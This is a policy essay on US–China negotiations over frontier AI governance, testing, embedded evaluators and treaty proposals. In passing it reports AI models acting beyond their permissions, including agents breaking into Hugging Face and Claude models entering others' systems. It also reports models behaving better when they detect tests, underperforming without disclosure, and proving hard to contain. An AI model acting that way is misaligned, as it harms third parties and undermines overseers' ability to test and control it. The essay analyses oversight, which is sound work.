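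A harder case would be a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but at a Chinese bank. Washington would have good reason to tell Beijing quickly that a runaway model, not an American spy agency, was responsible. But a real attacker would give the same explanation. Beijing could believe it only with evidence, such as the model's activity logs, which would expose how an American company works. So even the second rung needs some of the access that belongs to the fourth.

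### What November produced

The two sides brought different agendas to the next round. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account tied to China's state broadcaster, reports that negotiators left specific issues for November because time was short in September. It lists three that the governments could take up. The first is how to classify risks, including what counts as a severe loss of control. The second is which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens to a side that doesn't report. The third is bringing more countries into the discussion.

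Bessent wanted to start with protocols for shared dangers such as runaway agents and non-state hackers, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that by 10 November he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. That would be a start on the third rung.

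The American and Chinese agendas overlap on runaway AI systems but conflict over whether to include more countries. Kratsios responded to the September deal by warning that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Including more countries would come close to the drift Kratsios warned against.

The results reported in November came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on the 19th. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of them. Bessent announced a more concrete understanding that people must be involved in military decisions made with AI.

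The scope of that understanding is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent applied it both to "any military decisions" and only to "major" military operations in the same interview. Because an army makes thousands of small decisions for every major operation, only the broader version would restrict daily practice much. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, because satellites can't detect whether a person approved a decision.

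On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Abiri welcomed the incident channel but noted that it helps only after something has gone wrong. Abiri thinks the natural next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. An agency would start with that subject, which Abiri was still proposing as the next topic three years after the Bletchley summit.

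### When restraint pays

A simple model from game theory helps explain why the two governments can talk much more easily than they can accept limits. In the model, each government either restrains its developers or lets them race. Each gets 3 points if both show restraint and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 points for its lead and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented, but their order reflects a common view of the contest.

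With these payoffs, trust doesn't remove the incentive to break the agreement. Even a government that was certain its rival would comply would get 4 points for breaking it and only 3 for keeping it.

Suppose each side has a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough to resume racing before the cheat gains an advantage. A cheat who is caught gets 1 point, the value of an open race, so cheating on an honest rival is worth 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d, on average. Mutual honesty is worth 3 points, so it is better than cheating when *d* exceeds one third. Early detection also protects the honest side, which gets 1 point instead of 0 when it catches its rival in time.

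If *p* is a government's confidence that its rival will comply, restraint is worth 3p + (1 − p)d and racing is worth p(4 − 3d) + (1 − p). Restraint is the better choice when

p > (1 − d) / 2d

A government that fears AI itself might value a lone lead at only 2 points, because the leader could lose control of its own system. The condition then becomes p > (1 − d)/2. The table compares the two cases.

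| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Confidence needed if a lone lead is worth 4 | Confidence needed if it is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No confidence is enough | 50% |
| 25% | No confidence is enough | 37.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 5% |

If verification is good enough, a government does slightly better by restraining its own developers even when it expects its rival to cheat nine times in ten. This is the simplest argument that governments can reach an agreement without trusting each other. Fear of the technology also helps, but mostly when verification is poor.

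The model assumes that both governments prefer shared restraint to an open race. But a government that expects to win and isn't much afraid of what it is building might value the race at 3.5 points, more than shared restraint. No amount of inspection would then persuade it to sign, because verification makes an agreement safe only for governments that already want one.

The chance of detection is good for a huge new data centre but much lower for a forbidden training run inside a permitted one, at least until chips carry meters. For now, this difference favours limits on things that outsiders can see.

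### Signals from both capitals

The leaders' statements give some idea of how they rank restraint and racing. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that at the White House in September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump sounded more open in early November, telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November, the day of the "minimum guardrails" remark in Shenzhen, he also said "I won't allow that" about strong regulations meant to control the technology. The statements are compatible if the guardrails are small, which would allow a channel for communicating about incidents and perhaps shared tests, but not a cap on training.

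The strongest Chinese signal came that month from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

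If the party's leaders believe the essay, they would place less value on leading alone, and a bargain would be easier to reach. But China is behind, so it gives up nothing by asking for rules that would mainly slow American companies, and such calls are popular with the governments that signed up in Shanghai. A better test would be whether China restricts one of its own leading developers, for example by holding back an open-weight release.

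### Chips as leverage and as a grievance

The chip premise and the buy-in premise are in tension. Losing access to chips is a penalty that states would feel, but China, the country the agency most needs to persuade, already faces chip restrictions.

American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation on 8 September 2026, twelve days before the New York talks. The Commerce Department announced its new limits on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and they took effect on the day of the meeting.

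American officials see no contradiction. Greer kept chip controls off the agenda in September, according to Huxiu. Bessent argued in November that competition would not affect the military understanding, and that a lead for American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, the controls are themselves a safety policy, because they keep the most capable systems in American hands whether or not China signs an agreement.

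The Chinese government treats the controls as a grievance it can set aside for a while. On 6 November He Lifeng expressed serious concern to Bessent and Greer about recent American trade restrictions but agreed in the same call to keep talking, according to Xinhua's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026). Both governments describe the relationship they want with words such as "respect", "fairness", "balance" and "reciprocity". China takes reciprocity to mean that Washington shouldn't define a serious incident alone, and could easily extend the argument to who may buy which chips.

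US chip controls have not stopped China from talking or from agreeing to report incidents. Those steps demand little of China, however, and the conflict between the controls and cooperation is likely to get worse as the commitments become more demanding. Inspectors would begin by asking for a list of chips. China would have to either include its smuggled chips, which would help Washington find and close the smuggling routes, or omit them and violate the agreement from the start. The United States could offer an amnesty for chips already in China, but that would reward the smugglers and weaken the controls.

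Withholding chips also gives a state a reason to join only if joining would end the restriction. Trager and colleagues would create that incentive by withholding chips from states that stay outside the agreement. The present US controls would do the same only if Washington promised to relax them in return for inspections, which would give up part of the lead that the controls exist to protect. The nuclear bargain worked in roughly this way, with technical help offered in exchange for safeguards. Even then, the offer might not tempt Beijing, given what Bessent called a "paucity of orders" for the H200.

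Denying China chips arguably makes it more likely to consent, because a country short of compute is more likely to lose an open race and so has more to gain from stopping it. But the same shortage makes an open race more attractive to the United States, which then has less reason to agree to a limit. China's leaders might also expect to catch up once Huawei and its suppliers improve, in which case they would prefer to wait, since a limit agreed today would keep them in second place. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan in much the same way. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", and the few orders for American chips suggest that Beijing is prepared to spend those years building its own.

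### What the Cold War rivals managed

The United States and the Soviet Union reached arms agreements while each assumed the other would cheat if it could. In 1972 they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers without admitting inspectors. Each counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites. They did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles.

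Limits thus came 15 years before inspectors, so countries need not take these steps in order. The limits could work without inspectors because they covered something visible from space. The AI equivalent would be a cap on the size or number of very large data centres. Satellites already find these, including in China, and neither government would have to open a laboratory to inspectors.

Such a cap would be much cruder than what agency designers have in mind. It would restrict harmless services along with dangerous training, and it would miss models trained at smaller sites, which become more common as training gets cheaper. It would also restrict the United States more than China, because the United States has most of the large sites. The two superpowers' missile launchers in 1972 were closer to equal in number, and neither country earned money from them.

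The precedent is more encouraging for incident reporting. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages had taken hours to arrive. They didn't have to trust each other's intentions to want a faster line. But both knew what the line was for, and the American and Chinese governments have not yet agreed on the purpose of an incident-reporting channel between them.

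### Can "eventually" be wrong?

Supporters of an agency can reply that diplomacy is slow and that both powers will eventually join, but no event could prove this prediction false. Supporters can explain a US rejection of global governance in 2025 by saying it is too early, and count a US agreement to a dialogue in 2026 as progress. The prediction that a disaster will bring the governments together can't be tested either, unless someone specifies how large the disaster must be and how soon afterwards they will cooperate.

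Specifying a rung and a date makes the premise testable. An inspectorate needs the fourth rung before governments lose the power to require tracking and metering in new chips. On Ansari's estimates, they could lose that power between about 2032 and 2036.

Progress so far allows only a crude comparison with those dates. The two governments took 34 months to go from talking at Bletchley to agreeing on an incident channel. At that pace, two more steps would bring inspectors in May 2032, and a third would bring limits in March 2035. But this extrapolates from a single step, which the governments haven't yet fully committed to, and the remaining steps are harder. However, crises have shortened such timetables before. A treaty banning most nuclear tests came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

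Shorter-term forecasts would be more useful, because people could act on the results. Suppose a supporter thinks there is a 60% chance that the two powers are on course for inspections. The supporter also expects a published definition of an AI incident by the end of 2027, with a probability of 80% if the powers are on course and 30% if they aren't. If no definition appears by then, the supporter should lower the 60% to 30%, and a supporter who wouldn't do so was not making a forecast. The 30% is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28), where 0.12 is 0.6 × 0.2 and 0.28 is 0.4 × 0.7.

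Other events could also serve as tests, such as a trial alert sent through the channel, experts from both governments running the same evaluations on one model, or a first exchange of visits by officials to each other's data centres. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to deal with tariffs. Defining "incident" would be a modest thing to ask of them. Without a definition, the two governments may not learn what the channel covers until one of them tries to use it.

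## Less noticed premises: danger can be tested for, and governments can bind companies

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on rules for frontier AI, each would still have to find out whether a model broke them and make its own companies obey. Most designs for an agency also rely on three premises that their authors rarely argue for:

- The testing premise: tests can show whether a model is dangerous.
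- The release premise: the right time to check a model is just before its developer releases it.
- The authority premise: governments can bind their own AI companies, and will do so.

### What a certificate would have to measure

Every design more ambitious than a scientific panel needs some kind of test. Belfield's agency would judge models by what they can do, and a standards body like ICAO would rely on national regulators to test models in much the same way. Nuclear inspectors have an easier target because they can work from a fixed quantity, and nobody has a comparable number for an AI model. The IAEA plans its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium, from which a state might be able to make a bomb.

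A certificate of safety would instead have to cover several properties. One is capability, meaning what the model can do when skilled testers try to get the most out of it. Another is propensity, meaning what the model tends to do without being asked, such as breaking rules to finish a task. Testers would also need to know whether the model's safeguards hold up against a determined user. Finally, they would have to examine the company's procedures and controls, because many risks depend as much on these as on the model, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. For example, a company might fail to monitor some of the places where its staff use a model.

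Capability tests are the most developed tests for danger. If a model completes a simulated attack on a company network, as in the tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute, it has that ability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or instructions.

Tests of propensity also need a very large number of runs to rule out rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its tasks, the chance that n independent test runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest rate that n clean runs can't rule out with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. To show that it was below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs.

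Rare misbehaviour matters because companies give their models so many tasks. A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks has a 99% chance of passing a test of 1,000 tasks. If a company then gave it a million tasks a day, it would misbehave about ten times a day.

This calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in real use. Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the main limits of testing models just before release. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more tests only adds false confidence. OpenAI has also found that a model can underperform without disclosing it.

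### How far testing had come by late 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the nonprofit evaluator METR write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that let AI speed up AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Researchers often rate a model by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The Washington think tank IFP reports that time horizons in software engineering double roughly every seven months.

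At that rate, the horizon grows about elevenfold in two years, from tasks that take a person eight hours to tasks that take more than two working weeks. To calibrate a test with tasks that long, researchers have to pay experts to do them. Preparing a thorough new test could then take longer than the month or so a regulator might have before a release.

Experts also disagree about what test results mean. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarks suggest capability began rising faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

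METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a closer comparison. Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. It gave METR a private version of its August risk report and a large amount of unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

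METR had far better access than most outside evaluators, and still could not say for certain whether the models had crossed the threshold. The companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), explains that much of the evidence METR saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to weigh the evidence as a whole. An agency that certifies models would have to make a pass-or-fail decision from evidence like this, and a company whose model failed would have good grounds for an appeal.

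The testing premise therefore holds much better for finding danger than for ruling it out. An agency could reasonably stop a model that had completed a dangerous task. If a model passed, the agency could certify only that particular testers, using particular methods, had found no danger by a certain date.

### Models that never reach a release check

Several recent schemes check models just before release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US government for assessment before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A presidential order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access up to 30 days before release. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory tests before release.

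This timing makes sense when the main worry is misuse by the public. Before a model is released, a criminal outside the company would have to steal it to use it. For an open-weight model, the days before release are also the last chance to stop it from spreading.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, however, came from OpenAI's own internal tests. OpenAI at first described the stronger of the two models involved as a "pre-release model", but later said in its technical report that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype it did not intend to release. An agency's release check would never have covered such a prototype, though it would eventually have covered a pre-release model.

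Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief Amodei (2026) wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but warned that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. Other companies besides OpenAI had such problems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident.

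Outsiders learned the details largely because OpenAI chose to share them, and Platformer notes that no law required it to make so much public. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate for six days, and they wrote a 91-page report. An agency that relied on such voluntary disclosure would learn least from the companies with the most to hide.

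Concern about the gap between internal and public models widened in November 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

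The index scores Anthropic published in December suggest a smaller gap. But Axios may have been describing other models, and a general index can miss the specific abilities that worry staff.

If companies keep their most dangerous models in-house, a release check will cover only the safer ones. Anthropic is already doing this to some extent. On 30 November, its chief executive announced a pause in general releases of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The pause may protect the public, but an agency that acted only at release could not examine the new models that Anthropic's staff went on using. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

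An agency could instead require checks during training and before a company's own staff start using a model. It would then need to know what is happening inside the company from week to week.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to provide that knowledge. They are outside experts who work in a company's offices with access similar to an employee's, so they can watch models being developed and talk to the people who build them. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026, citing bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI that month.

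By December, outside evaluators were working with both companies or had agreed to do so:

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice |
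| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and fix training runs |

METR's access at Anthropic is the widest. Six METR employees there have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

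Those redactions can be large. In METR's October assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it shows.

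OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's first project will last six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to an audit.

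Apollo Research's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are especially strict about information from employees. Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

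Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. These limits would make it hard for an employee to raise a concern quietly.

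OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It is right about the standards, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes the same point, adding that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less access than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of that promise.

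Money could also compromise the evaluators' independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Yet Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture's ordinary business includes helping clients adopt AI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A bank, by comparison, would not be allowed to buy its supervisor. Neither the planned investment nor the reported interest in Goodfire shows that an evaluator has softened a finding.

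Bank supervisors also work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR and Apollo can only publish their findings. An international agency might have more formal power than they do but less access to information, because its staff would come from many countries, including some with competing AI industries. If Anthropic withholds METR's best evidence from the public to avoid helping competitors, it would have even more reason to withhold that evidence from inspectors who might take it back to their own countries.

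### What Washington did in 2026

Evaluators have access to these companies by invitation. A government would have to use its authority to make that access compulsory, and several agency designs assume that it will. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would certify states according to how they regulate their developers. The MAGIC plan would begin with national moratoria on large training runs, which governments would impose on their own companies.

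The US government showed in June 2026 that it could bind an AI company. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

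The presidential order of the same month described its testing framework as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its two best products is likely to feel pressure to comply with a government request.

The government has this power, but others can't easily rely on it. Export controls mainly concern who gets a product, so they are poorly suited to regulating what a company does with a model in its own offices, where the Hugging Face attack began. The government can also change its mind quickly, and outsiders can't easily check what it demands. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

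The companies' next commitment was public but had no legal force. On 29 September Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes its four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. A team inside the company checks that those controls work.
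3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole process.

The accord gets the timing right, since its controls apply during training and not only at release. It also says companies should keep their models from hacking into other systems. But it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Amazon, which makes the strongest American open-weight model, was not among the signatories.

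*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington choosing self-regulation in response to a run of safety failures. The accord leaves room for later laws. Amodei called it only "a start" and has since proposed legislation that would require testing and embedded evaluators. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

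An international standards body would struggle to certify this arrangement. Auditors who applied ICAO's method to federal AI policy would find a government that has shown it can stop a model, a framework whose terms are secret and an accord that no court can enforce. California and New York have frontier AI laws, but a foreign government would want to know what the federal government had promised.

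The government also needs enough staff to check what companies tell it. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which leads federal testing, at least $84 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest about $400 million a year, nearly five times as much. If those plans go ahead and Congress does not act, the best-funded evaluators in the country will depend on the industry they evaluate.

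China's government has shown its power differently, by discouraging its technology companies from buying American chips that would have helped them. It could probably restrict a developer too, but it is much less clear whether it wants to, since strong open-weight models help Chinese companies compete abroad.

### Binding a company and being bound

A government that can control its companies may still refuse to let an international body decide how it uses that control. Washington suspended Anthropic's models without asking any other country and restored them when it chose. Under a treaty, it might have to keep a model off the market because an agency in Vienna or Shanghai thought the tests inadequate, or suspend one that its own army was using. Washington couldn't drop such a commitment at will, so other countries would value it and Washington would hesitate to make it.

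Domestic authority is still necessary. A president who promised that American companies would admit inspectors could not keep the promise if those companies were free to refuse. But more authority at home doesn't make a government more willing to share it, and may reduce its interest in an agency, since it can already deal with its own developers. It still cannot inspect developers in China on its own, and China would expect the same access in return.

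The treaty banning chemical weapons shows how a government can accept inspectors and still keep final authority over inspections. The United States ratified it in 1997 and in 1998 passed a law requiring American companies to admit international inspectors, who need a warrant if the owner objects. The same law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

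Similar exceptions in an AI treaty would do more damage. Chemical inspectors can learn a lot from the many ordinary factories that no president would bother to protect. In AI, a president would most want to keep foreign inspectors out of the few laboratories that hold the strongest unreleased models.

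## How later proposals revised the premises

Proposals since 2024 have fixed some of these weaknesses, usually by relying less on one premise and more on another. For instance, a plan that rewards states for joining needs something scarce to offer them.

### Chips in return for regulation

In the plan that Belfield published in September 2024, the reward is access to advanced AI chips. The plan has four institutions:

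1. Domestic regulation, under which governments make frontier developers announce large training runs, protect their models from theft, open their data centres to auditors and share the results of safety tests.
2. An International AI Agency, which grows out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, monitors the national regimes and helps to spread the benefits of AI.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states with a certified regime may import the best chips.
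4. A partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies carry out frontier training together.

The reward also works inside each country. A government could let a company assemble a large cluster only if the company followed the rules, which gives regulators a stronger sanction than a fine. To check compliance, Belfield suggests that auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would respond late, but a chip busy serving customers presumably would too. The auditor would learn nothing about the work itself, which protects trade secrets.

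Trager and colleagues had already suggested refusing chips to states outside their organisation. Belfield builds the whole scheme around offering chips in return for membership. This gives governments a reason to join, which repairs part of the buy-in premise. But it also makes the scheme depend heavily on the chip premise, and it works best on the states that matter least. Most countries have to import AI chips, but few of them train frontier models. China makes some of its own chips and has turned away some American chips it could have bought. Nobody could easily refuse the United States chips that its own companies design.

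The partnership partly avoids the problem by leaving agreements with adversaries to the last of its five phases. Until then, China would face a bloc that pooled its money and chips for frontier training, which could encourage China to race.

Belfield also expects the compute threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues wanted theirs to fall. A rising threshold keeps the agency focused on five to ten large companies and spares small developers the expense. But it also removes a dangerous capability from oversight once that capability takes little compute to reproduce.

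This choice made more sense under Belfield's forecast that a single training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, more than any start-up could raise. The largest known run is still about 400 times smaller, and the size of a run is no longer a reliable way to tell who is at the frontier.

### A treaty that also restricts research

Belfield wanted frontier training to continue under supervision. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would stop it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely.

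The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. People could keep using existing models.

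Scher and colleagues also want governments to find the chips that companies have already bought. Registering only new chips would not be enough, even though they soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Asking owners to come forward would not be enough either, because the US and Chinese governments would each assume that the other was hiding some. Intelligence agencies and police would therefore have to search for them.

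These limits would loosen as algorithms improve, so the draft also restricts research into better ones. It is the most direct repair of the compute-measure premise in any of these proposals. Lowering the threshold only follows gains in efficiency, while a research ban is meant to prevent them. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for the ban:

- Ordinary gains in efficiency would eventually force governments to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong.
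- Progress sometimes jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal gains, and another such jump might come with little warning.
- An approach other than deep learning might need far less compute, in which case counting chips would be of little use.

To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

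### When the treaty would stop working

Scher and colleagues believed that their plan was technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They also described developments that would weaken it:

- Someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. Governments would then have to control inference as well, which is more invasive.
- AI becomes able to do much of AI research, and finds algorithms efficient enough to offset the limits on hardware.
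- Chips spread more widely, or states build large secret data centres.
- Developers find ways to improve AI that need much less training compute. Scher and colleagues saw early signs of this in reasoning models.

They put no figures on any of these, so nobody can say exactly when the plan would expire. The second development had gone furthest by late 2026. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote that AI agents could perform some research tasks that would take skilled people several days (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

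This also weakens the research ban. If a permitted model can help design a better algorithm, one person with access to it may be able to do the work of several, and a government can no longer estimate how much research is possible by counting skilled people. To enforce the ban, it would need to know what people ask their models to do, which is the control of inference that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

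Small experiments are another gap, because an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of full speed could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. A secret group could therefore test many ideas each year without entering a monitored facility. The ban might still slow progress a good deal if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable improvements appear only at large scale. But research leaves far fewer traces than a data centre, so Washington and Beijing would find it much harder to reassure each other about it.

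Restricting research also raises a moral objection, because governments would keep track of researchers and decide which ideas were too dangerous to study. Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are "controversial and normally a bad idea", and that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also note that governments already restrict the publication of nuclear research, and suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is as near and as dangerous as they believe, but it gives less assurance that governments would give up the powers once the danger had passed.

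The treaty also cannot work unless the buy-in premise holds. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They accept that the political will does not yet exist and that their plan would give up the American lead, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the limits later.

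### OpenAI's US-led body

On 13 May 2026, hours before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, Lehane said that OpenAI would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane again offered the IAEA as a model. Governments could start by linking the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to safety institutes in other countries.

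OpenAI's leaders added detail over the next two months. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up. Altman suggested a standards forum to heads of state at the G7 summit in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). In a newspaper article on 1 July, which SiliconANGLE (2026) summarised, he proposed that the forum give countries and companies access to the technology if they follow its rules.

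The plan differs from OpenAI's 2023 post in two useful ways. It starts with institutes that already test models, so the agency would not have to spend years recruiting staff and learning how to evaluate AI. Lehane also wants the underlying national rules to depend on capability, which reduces the reliance on training compute. Both changes make the plan depend more on the testing premise. Linking the institutes also does not give them power over any company.

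Altman's incentive resembles Belfield's, except that the reward is AI itself instead of chips. That reward's value depends on how slowly capabilities spread. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to "increasingly approach today's frontier" and become broadly available. If a country can download a similar model a few months later, the forum offers only a head start. A head start may be very useful to a government that wants to repair its computer networks before attackers have the same tools, but it is much less than the lasting advantage a state gets from nuclear technology.

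China has even less reason to join for this reward because it has strong models of its own. It would also have to accept American leadership while setting up its own organisation in Shanghai. Washington had rejected global governance of AI and was no more certain to join. OpenAI's plan names the two governments that its 2023 post left out, but it still lacks their consent.

### The staff letter of July 2026

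*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter by employees of frontier AI companies, began from the admission that nobody yet has the means to do what these plans require. It appeared on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It had 1,171 signatures at one count, and Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

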